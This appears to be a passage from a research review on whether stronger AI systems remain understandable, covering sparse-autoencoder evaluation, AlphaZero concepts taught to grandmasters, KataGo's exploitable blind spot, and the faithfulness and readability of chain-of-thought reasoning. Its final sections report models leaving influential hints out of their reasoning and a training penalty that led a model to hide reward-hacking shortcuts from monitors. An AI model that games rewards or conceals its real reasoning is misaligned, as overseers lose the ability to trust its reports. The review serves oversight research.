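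### Scoring an explanation without reading it

The automated tests turn out to have a weakness much like elimination. In a test called fuzzing, an AI judge reads an explanation and a passage with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a widely used version of the test marked an average of 1.9 words in passages that activated the feature and 3.6 in passages that did not. A rule that only counted the marks, and knew how many to expect in the second kind of passage, was right 96.9% of the time. The AI judges, which read the explanations, were right 83.8% of the time. (Both figures give the two kinds of passage equal weight.)

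This does not prove that the judges relied on the number of marks. In fact, one judge's score did not change when Chen removed such cues. The experiment shows that a high score alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good, but not that published rankings of features are wrong.

A more basic problem is that sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights score almost as well as those trained on real ones, a finding Chen reports from other researchers' work. A feature can therefore be easy to explain even if the model has learned nothing. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices about how to run these tests account for most of the variation in their scores. Similar scores from different studies are therefore weak evidence that model size makes no difference.

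### How much activity remains unexplained

A sparse autoencoder reproduces a model's activity imperfectly, and people cannot use its features to examine what it misses. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computation.

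The same reconstruction scores well on a more common measure, recovering 98.2% of the performance that GPT-4 loses when researchers set the layer's activity to zero. But zeroing a layer does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction can score well. The small remaining loss can account for much of the difference between a strong model and a weaker one.

Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. With the same number of features active at once, larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly. This is the clearest evidence that stronger language models are harder to describe completely. The missing features may still be ordinary, since a larger model may know more everyday things, such as the names of more towns.

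Gao and colleagues found that the mistake of accepting too broad a description also gets worse as autoencoders gain more features and those features become more specific. In one example, a feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" got a high score even though it also covered many phrases that did not activate the feature.

Some of the missing activity may not consist of undiscovered features. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied models with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters and split the autoencoders' error into a part that a linear formula could predict from the model's activity and a part that it could not. As the autoencoders grew, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size in the middle layers, provided the number of features active at once was fixed. A new autoencoder trained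 on that part found features that were less interpretable. Both parts of the error affected the model's predictions in proportion to their size, so the unexplained activity was not just harmless noise.

The amount left unexplained also depends on the tool. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained on text from a single field explained about 15–20% more of the variation in the same models' activity than general-purpose ones. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) found that autoencoders reconstructed the activity of larger language models better, but the three autoencoders it compared also allowed very different shares of their features to be active at once.

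A fair comparison would use matching autoencoders on models of different sizes, and Google has now released a suitable set. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders for five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with the same options for dictionary size and number of active features. Researchers could give people the same recognition task for all five models and measure how much of each model's activity the features leave out. They would need to report both results, because a larger model's named features could be just as easy to recognise but account for less of what the model does.

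## What do superhuman game programs know that people do not?

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, some of whom first took it for a mistake. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally beside an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, where players rarely did because it lets the opponent secure a lot of territory. AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an exceptionally strong new idea that people still discuss as an example of superhuman knowledge.

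One surprising move can't show that a program has a concept people lack. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: more calculation, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. Someone who could calculate as far ahead as AlphaGo might have found AlphaGo's move 37 using ordinary ideas.

Games are still the best test of Olah's prediction of alien concepts, because ratings measure how far programs outplay people and players have written down their own concepts for centuries. Most of the evidence comes from chess. It shows that a program can arrive at many human concepts by itself, and that grandmasters can learn some of the unfamiliar ideas it uses. It does not yet show whether such ideas get harder to learn as programs get stronger.

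### Human concepts without human games

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. Its network takes a position, assigns a probability to each possible move and predicts the game's result. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations before the program chooses a move. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examines the network without the search.

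They expressed human concepts as formulas that give a value for any position. Some of the formulas came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation rules people wrote by hand, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept, they trained linear probes on every layer of the network, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. They repeated this for versions of the network saved throughout training. For concepts with a numerical value, the score was

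r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the concept's value in a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

The probes detected concepts ranging from whether a player is in check to whether the opponent threatens checkmate. They could also predict Stockfish's overall score for a position, with r² above 0.75 from the middle of the network once it had trained for 64,000 steps. Scores were generally low for the untrained network, so the network learned most of these concepts rather than getting them from its design.

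The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluations from human concepts. Together with the probes and the program's opening moves, this gives a rough timeline:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the value of the pieces) and space start to help predict AlphaZero's evaluation |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility start to help too |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | The network learns most of what it will learn about material |
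| 25,000 to 60,000 | It adopts standard opening moves |
| About 32,000 | Scores for many probes begin to rise sharply |
| After 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces are close to those people use |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, examined games played between successive versions before he saw the other results. He thought the version at 32,000 training steps valued pieces better than the one at 16,000, and that the version at 64,000 handled king safety better than the one at 32,000. His account is consistent with the timeline from the other results.

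This comparison isolates playing strength better than most because the versions share the same design and size, differing in how long they trained and the quality of the games they learned from. As AlphaZero got stronger during this period, human concepts became easier to read from its activity. This also supports the convergence theories, since AlphaZero developed something close to king safety without human games to imitate.

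### The concepts that faded

As AlphaZero grew stronger, probes predicted Stockfish's measure of threats more accurately at first, then less accurately. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's measure of material also became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers.

The earlier version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), offers several explanations. The network may use the information in its early layers and then discard it, or it may store the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. AlphaZero may also value threats differently from Stockfish. The measure of threats combines facts about the board with a judgment of how much each threat matters. Probes for more specific facts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, remained accurate, so AlphaZero may have kept the facts but given them different weight. This would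 be unsurprising, since it reliably beat earlier engines.

The largest mismatches between the probe and Stockfish also had a recognisable cause. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's search completes an exchange before its formula evaluates the position, so the formula doesn't have to account for half-finished exchanges, whereas AlphaZero's network has to look ahead to how they will end.

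When two ideas work equally well, chance may decide which of them a program learns. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times from different random starting weights and compared its replies to the Ruy Lopez, a classic chess opening. Two of four runs gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly favoured a different reply. Many experts consider the two replies equally good, so the game itself did little to favour one over the other.

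In the 2023 preprint of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero also uses human concepts. They adjusted its activity in the direction that represented a known strategic concept, then gave it puzzles that called for that concept. Its performance improved, and it improved most with the directions that best represented their concepts. At least some human concepts are therefore decision features in AlphaZero.

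Human concepts still leave much of AlphaZero's activity unexplained. McGrath and colleagues split this activity into recurring patterns without looking for particular concepts, and they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

### What separates a chosen line from a rejected one

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't already have. They compared two versions of the program whose strength differed by 75 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games for which the two versions chose different moves, because these were likely to involve something the program learned late in training.

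For each position, AlphaZero's search produces the line of play it considers best, along with alternatives that it explored and rejected. The researchers recorded the network's activity at each step of the chosen line, z⁺, and of a clearly worse line, z⁻. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activity that separated the two:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

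The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v. Minimising it favours a direction that uses only a few of the network's thousands of values. A direction of all zeros doesn't count, because it would satisfy the condition trivially. For example, suppose the network's activity has only two values, (5, 2) in the chosen line and (3, 2) in the rejected one. The direction (1, 0) separates them using the first value alone, because 5 is more than 3.

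The program may choose a line because it contains more of a concept, such as piece activity, or less of one, such as the loss of a piece. In the second case, the inequality is reversed. Comparing the best line with several worse ones that branch off at different points makes v less likely to reflect a peculiarity of one position.

A direction found this way has no name, so the researchers showed what it represents by collecting other positions in which it separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. They used these positions as chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the answer.

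### Filtering for teachable and new

Most of the directions were of no use for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters.

The first stage tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. The researchers trained it to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions, then tested it on others. Students trained this way improved much more than a control student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of the concept's positions, they reached a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

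The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games, and ran both sets through AlphaZero's network. From each set they extracted the main directions in which the network's activity varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the first k directions of each set:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

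They kept a concept only if this was positive for every value of k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

The novelty score shows that AlphaZero's games represent a concept better than human games do, but people may still have thought of the idea. The score may also favour AlphaZero's games because the researchers found the concepts in those games. They acknowledge that new chess ideas usually resemble known ones, and that the new part may be how a player combines familiar ideas in a particular kind of position.

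### Four grandmasters

The four players were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and reported the scores without names.

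| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which corresponds to 7 of 16. Together, the players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, as well as before on three and worse on two.

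In one of the first puzzles, White has to decide where to develop a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural move that follows the usual advice to bring out the pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead, which tempts Black to chase it away by moving a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose, but Black's pawn is now on h6, which weakens the defence of Black's king.

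That weakness matters several moves later. In one line, White gives up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. White gets no quick checkmate in return and continues to develop the other pieces. White stands better after the sacrifice only because Black's pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be lost.

Provoking a pawn move is an old idea, and the grandmaster called this use of it clever after seeing AlphaZero's analysis. In a second puzzle for the same concept, which looks quite different, White advances a pawn that shelters its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, but admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the four new ones.

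The concept is only partly legible to people. The players could sometimes recognise it in a new position, but nobody has described it well enough for someone else to find it without examples.

### What the scores leave open

The improvement is probably more than luck, but the study is small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The average gain would still be more than twice the error, but this calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent, although only four people produced the results.

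The larger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions, although it had a control of this kind for the AI students. The grandmasters may have learned that the puzzles tended to have quiet or counterintuitive answers, and looked for such moves the second time. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance.

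Other features of the study could make the scores too low. In the final round, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, so they may have learned more than their answers show. They also had limited time and could not play out their own ideas against AlphaZero to find the flaws.

After filtering, the grandmasters saw only concepts that another program had learned from examples and that a simple direction in the network's activity could represent. Their success shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, but it doesn't show what share. The discarded concepts aren't evidence that some ideas are unlearnable, since many of them may have been familiar already or relevant to only one position.

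Grandmasters did not always learn even these selected concepts. The preprint describes one that involves gaining space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle for this concept before the lesson, but missed AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a pawn at the edge of the board, but the grandmaster expected Black to hold on to an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give material and king safety more weight, and may need more examples to learn this concept.

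Some unfamiliar moves reflect different goals rather than different knowledge. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero made a move that led to an immediate draw. A grandmaster objected that other moves also secured the draw while giving the opponent chances to make a mistake. AlphaZero had learned by playing an equally strong opponent, so it had no reason to set traps.

### Early and late layers of one model

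In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) conclude, more pessimistically, that the chess model they studied becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable. The model is a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. The researchers trained probes to detect six strategic concepts in it, such as control of the centre and a knight on a well-protected advanced square. In the early layers, the probes were right about 80% to 85% of the time for well-defined concepts. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%.

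But the study compares different layers of one model, and the model uses all of them to choose each move. The early layers work out features of the position, and the later layers use these to choose a move. Information needed in the early layers may no longer be readable in the final ones. For example, a program that checks whether a shopping basket costs more than £50 must add up the prices, but it outputs only yes or no, so the total can't be read from its output.

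A weak chess model could show the same decline from early to late layers, or a steeper one, so researchers would need to compare weaker and stronger models to find out whether strength makes human concepts harder to read. In AlphaZero, many probe scores levelled off or fell in the later layers, yet scores for many of the same concepts rose as training made the program stronger.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read a move from every layer of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that learned through self-play as AlphaZero did. They did this by skipping the remaining layers and sending the activity straight to the part of the network that chooses moves. In a tournament between the layers, moves from the first layer earned a rating of 609, compared with 2,268 for the complete network. Training had shaped the early layers to prepare information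 for the later ones, not to choose moves, so it would be misleading to treat them as weaker players. Up to the middle of the network, the layers' rankings of the possible moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking.

The late layers also had at least one preference that people can readily understand, even if much else in them remains unexplained. Sandmann and colleagues measured how strongly each layer favoured positions with particular human concepts, and found that the last layers increasingly favoured safe play over aggression. When they steered the network away from this preference, its choice of move often changed.

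Another experiment did vary skill while keeping the model's weights fixed. Maia-3, a chess model that imitates human players, takes a rating as part of its input. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026), raising that rating from 700 to 2,500 moved the computation behind certain tactical moves deeper into the network, by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 of a layer out of eight. A probe fixed to one layer could therefore miss a concept at high skill. The experiment doesn't test Olah's prediction, because Litman did not test how recognisable the features were and Maia-3 imitates human play instead of surpassing it. But probing for human concepts at each skill setting would be a better comparison than probing different layers.

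Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Accuracy fell for all six concepts, for example from 83.6% to 72.4% for the knight concept with their best type of probe. The researchers take this as evidence that the model had memorised familiar patterns. But the probes themselves may also have relied on patterns from ordinary chess. They had few examples to learn from, and the Chess960 set had only 40 positions per concept. The model does play much worse at Chess960, which supports the researchers' view of its chess ability, but the probe results alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

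### What Go players learned

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) studied human learning in Go on a much larger scale, using a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. The moves became significantly better after AlphaGo's victory over Lee. The study concludes that players picked up new ideas from programs, which then led them to develop more of their own.

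This is evidence that people can learn from superhuman play. Players had studied Go for centuries, yet programs helped them improve within a few years. However, the study can't show that AlphaGo's victory alone caused the improvement, since players also gained better tools for analysing their games during this period.

Better moves by human players are also weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. A professional can memorise a program's opening moves without knowing why they work, just as a mathematician can accept a computer-checked AI proof before understanding it. A program judged the players' moves, so copying a program would raise a player's score even without understanding. New ideas that players developed themselves are better evidence, especially if they work in positions the players had not studied with a program. A test like the one for chess grandmasters, but with a control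 group and many more players, could show how much of the improvement came from understanding.

### Positions that people read better

Superhuman programs also make mistakes that much weaker players can recognise. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 chess puzzles for which an intermediate layer of Leela's network found the right move but the complete network chose another. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate, and about half of those were forced mates in two moves. The part of the network that predicts results nearly always rated the position after the right move more highly than the one after Leela's choice. Steering the network away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the solutions. The network was playing without search, so the full engine may still find many of the moves.

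Go programs have made mistakes even when they used search to look ahead. In 2022, Lan and colleagues found that adding one or two irrelevant stones to a position could make strong Go programs choose moves that a beginner would recognise as bad. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that they had trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general.

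The opponent's main method was to let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surround and capture it. KataGo kept treating the ring as safe until it was too late to save. Human players could see the danger, and a strong amateur learned to beat superhuman programs with the same method without a computer's help.

KataGo's blind spot does not fit Olah's curve. The program was far better than people at Go overall but could not reliably judge whether a ring of stones was safe, which people can do by checking whether the ring has any way to avoid capture. Someone overseeing such a program could not assume that an odd-looking move reflected knowledge they lacked, because it might be a mistake they could recognise.

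## Do stronger language models give reasons that people can follow and that are true?

The grandmasters had to infer AlphaZero's ideas from its moves, whereas a language model can put its reasons into words. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. This text helps an overseer only if it is readable, meaning that a person can follow it, and faithful, meaning that it reports what actually influenced the model's decision. A model can write clear reasons that had no influence on its answer, or reach its answer through notes that only it can read. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether more capable models give more faithful reasons, and the newest results show no steady trend. The reasoning of leading models was mostly readable in 2025, but training on hard problems can make it less so.

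### Changing one word

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing one thing in the question. They then check whether the answer changes and whether the stated reason mentions what they changed.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5, a language model with 72 billion parameters. The model was given a text in which an older man was sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and had to judge whether the man was outdoors. It put a probability of 99.8% on "neutral", meaning that the text does not settle the question, and its explanation was that he might be sweeping inside a building. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the model put 93.8% on the man being outdoors, and its explanation was that sweeping the ground implied this.

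But the man was sweeping the ground in the first version too, and the model had not judged that to be enough. Adding the word "greyish" changed the answer, but the explanation doesn't mention it, so the explanation is unfaithful even though it sounds reasonable. In another case, adding the word "exultantly" changed the answer and the explanation mentioned it, so the explanation passed the test.

An explanation that repeated the whole question would always pass, because it would mention every word that mattered. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count how often explanations mention added words that made no difference. Suppose 100 added words change the answer and the explanations mention 60 of them, while 900 change nothing and the explanations mention 90 of those. The two shares are t = 0.6 and f = 0.1. For explanations of a single length, the researchers' score works out as:

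score = (1 + t − f) / 2 = 0.75

Repeating the whole question makes both shares 1 and gives a score of 0.5, no better than mentioning words at random.

A high score shows only that an explanation mentions a word, not that it describes the word's role correctly. The test also covers only the changes that researchers make, so it can miss other influences on the answer.

### Reasoning that a stronger model does not need

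Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether models use their written reasoning by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changed. In one problem, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied these figures and chose the correct answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer evidently depended on the written steps.

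Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems like this one, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions.

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by measuring how often a model's answer changed when it reasoned first. On seven of eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. Models smaller than 13 billion gained little from reasoning and mostly changed their answers less often. On addition problems, reasoning had less effect as the models got larger and the sums got easier. This is probably because a model that can already answer a question doesn't much need the steps it writes down.

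However, this measures reliance on the text, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. An explanation written after an answer cannot have influenced it, but it may still accurately describe what did.

The measure also depends on ability as well as faithfulness. A weak model that nearly always picks option A will give the same answer with and without reasoning, so its reasoning looks unfaithful. When *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) corrected for such preferences, the weaker models' high unfaithfulness scores became low. Accuracy accounted for about 74% of the variation in the corrected scores. The decline in faithfulness that Lanham and colleagues found may therefore mostly show that better models can answer without written reasoning.

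Siegel and colleagues found the opposite trend when they applied their test of added words to 75 models from 13 families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Within each family, larger models gave more faithful explanations, and faithfulness also rose with accuracy on the tasks.

Both results can be right, because a stronger model may depend less on the steps it writes and still be better at naming the word that changed its answer. But the second study used common-sense questions, where an accurate model's real reason is usually also the one that sounds best. Siegel and colleagues warn that such tests could overestimate faithfulness if models mainly conceal reasons that people would reject, such as a bias or an intention to deceive.

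### No steady trend in 2026

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds that larger models rely more on their written steps, whatever post-training they received. This contradicts the pattern from 2023. The same paper describes an experiment by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, who put errors into the mathematical reasoning of 13 models and found that larger models lost much less accuracy. This could mean that larger models don't use their written reasoning, or that they use it but detect and correct the errors.

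Other recent results in the paper's review do not show that stronger models are generally better in this respect. Hase and Potts found that larger models are not more faithful unless developers take extra steps to make them so. MonitorBench, which tests how well an observer can detect what drives a model's decision, found that more capable models tend to be harder to monitor. Monitoring worked better when the deciding factor shaped the intermediate steps and not only the final answer.

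*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports that reasoning is more faithful in languages with less training text. This fits the 2023 explanation, since models are usually weaker in those languages and may need the written steps more. If so, the same model can be more faithful on questions that are harder for it.

Many researchers now test faithfulness by adding a hint that points to a particular answer, selecting the cases in which the model switches to that answer, and checking whether its reasoning mentions using the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied this test to reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left the hint out, and they mentioned some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

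Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to 12 open models and six kinds of hint. A model's family and training method were better predictors of whether it would acknowledge a hint than its number of parameters was. Two ways of scoring the same outputs gave faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%, so comparing studies that score their results differently could easily hide a trend or create a false one.

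Which text people see also matters. In 55.4% of cases in the companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint but their final answer did not. The reverse almost never happened. The models were fairly open about following a user's opinion but tended not to mention using some other hints, including unethical ones. Someone who read only the answers would have judged these models much less faithful than someone who also read the reasoning.

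*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) noted that studies contradict one another about how faithfulness relates to model size and accuracy, perhaps because they test different models in different ways. It found more agreement that reasoning models are more faithful than ordinary ones. But reasoning models are also trained differently, so this does not show that capability itself improves faithfulness.

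### Clear steps that did little

Even when a model's reasoning as a whole affects its answer, readers may not be able to tell which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step affected the outcome and tested whether the text alone reveals this. The text revealed the important steps reasonably well when the final answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right. A wrong answer often follows from a visible mistake, while a correct solution may contain many sensible steps, only a few of which affected the outcome.

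This is a problem for anyone who approves a decision because its reasoning looks sound. They may check a step that had no effect and overlook the one that determined the decision. Training does not necessarily correct this. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that a model can learn to give correct answers without learning to write reasoning that others can check or that affects the answer.

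### How readable is the reasoning?

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured readability separately from faithfulness. They also measured coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro rated readability and coverage from 0 to 4. They used difficult questions, which models are unlikely to answer without reasoning, and kept only the correct answers.

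| Model | Readability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

No chain of thought scored below 50% for readability. Ratings dropped to between 0 and 50% when the researchers deliberately scrambled the text or rewrote it in an invented language, so the rating model could detect severe problems. But a capable language model may follow passages that would confuse a person, and the researchers acknowledge that models' reasoning could become unreadable in ways their checks did not cover. Another limitation is that the tested models date from 2025.

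Even when averages are high, occasional passages can make no sense to people. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a sample of GPT-5's reasoning that the evaluation organisation METR found. The sample includes the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", with stray quotation marks between them, before the model moves on to the final steps of writing some code.

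Unreadable passages in a model's reasoning may still be useful to the model. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, who found such passages in the reasoning of leading models and showed that removing them made the models perform considerably worse. This suggests that the passages carry information, though some of the drop in performance might have occurred because models don't normally write reasoning with pieces missing.

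In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the reasoning of the models they were testing. Accuracy stayed about the same, so whatever in the reasoning helped the models must have survived the rewording. Those models had learned from human text and human ratings, without the intensive training on problems that later produced reasoning models.

### Why training can make reasoning harder to read

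In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers often base the reward only on whether the final result is correct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that this removes a reason for models to write clearly. Earlier training relied almost entirely on text that people had written or judged, but a reward for correct answers is the same whether or not anybody can follow the steps.

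Language mixing gives some support to this. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through this kind of training, switched between English and Chinese. When its developers rewarded it for keeping to one language, its text became more readable but its performance fell. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages more on harder problems, while their final answers mostly stay in the user's language. A bilingual reader could follow much of this reasoning, so language mixing is a milder problem than GPT-5's fragments.

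Sullivan and Koller try to prove that some loss of readability is unavoidable. They define a model's drift as its average divergence from human language:

drift = average over questions of D(human text ‖ model's text)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model gives less probability to what people would write. They prove that drift has no upper limit when training rewards only correct answers, but has one when a model learns to imitate example solutions. They also prove that loosening any limit developers set on drift would raise the maximum possible reward.

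The last result is weaker than it sounds, because "text" here includes the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people get a question wrong 10% of the time, and a model writes exactly the reasoning that people would but gets the answer wrong only once in a million attempts. Its drift would be 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.999999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.000001), or about 1.06. This number would grow without limit as the model's errors became rarer, even though its reasoning would stay just as readable.

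Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection. They argue that human reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer on very hard problems, so a model that wrote the same reasoning and then answered correctly would have to be using the words in a different sense. This reply is persuasive for those problems, but less so for problems that people usually solve. Sullivan and Koller also acknowledge that their proof doesn't show how much drift a useful level of performance requires.

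Their experiment helps show when drift happens in practice. They trained three small models on school mathematics, either by rewarding correct answers or by having the models imitate written solutions. They then measured how readable the reasoning was by how accurately other language models could predict a solution's answer from its beginning, without seeing the question.

| Model | Correct before training | Correct after reward training | Readability compared with imitation |
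|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 8% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 3% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 61% | 79% | +0.02 |

A negative number means reward training produced less readable reasoning than imitation did. The results were similar when the researchers compared versions with roughly equal accuracy.

Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes from learning to solve unfamiliar problems. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, while Llama and Gemma had to learn something new. About two thirds of Qwen's measured gain came from learning to stop writing once it had given an answer. Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma also had more trouble following one another's reasoning after reward training than after imitation, which suggests that each copy had drifted in its own direction.

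The evidence is limited to three small models and one set of problems, with no human participants. The models used as readers may also have been trained on similar written solutions, which would make the imitated style easier for them to read. If the conclusion is right, though, capability alone does not make reasoning unreadable. The most capable of the three models drifted least, because the problems were not new to it. But developers keep training their best models on problems that earlier models could not solve, and those are the problems where we should expect the most drift.

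### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can also make readable reasoning less faithful when it rewards or penalises what the reasoning contains. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of these shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

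Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, according to a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start of training the change was roughly as follows:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
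| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Unmentioned shortcuts therefore became about four times as common. Someone who counted shortcut-related words in the model's reasoning would have thought the model had improved a lot, although it was probably taking more shortcuts.

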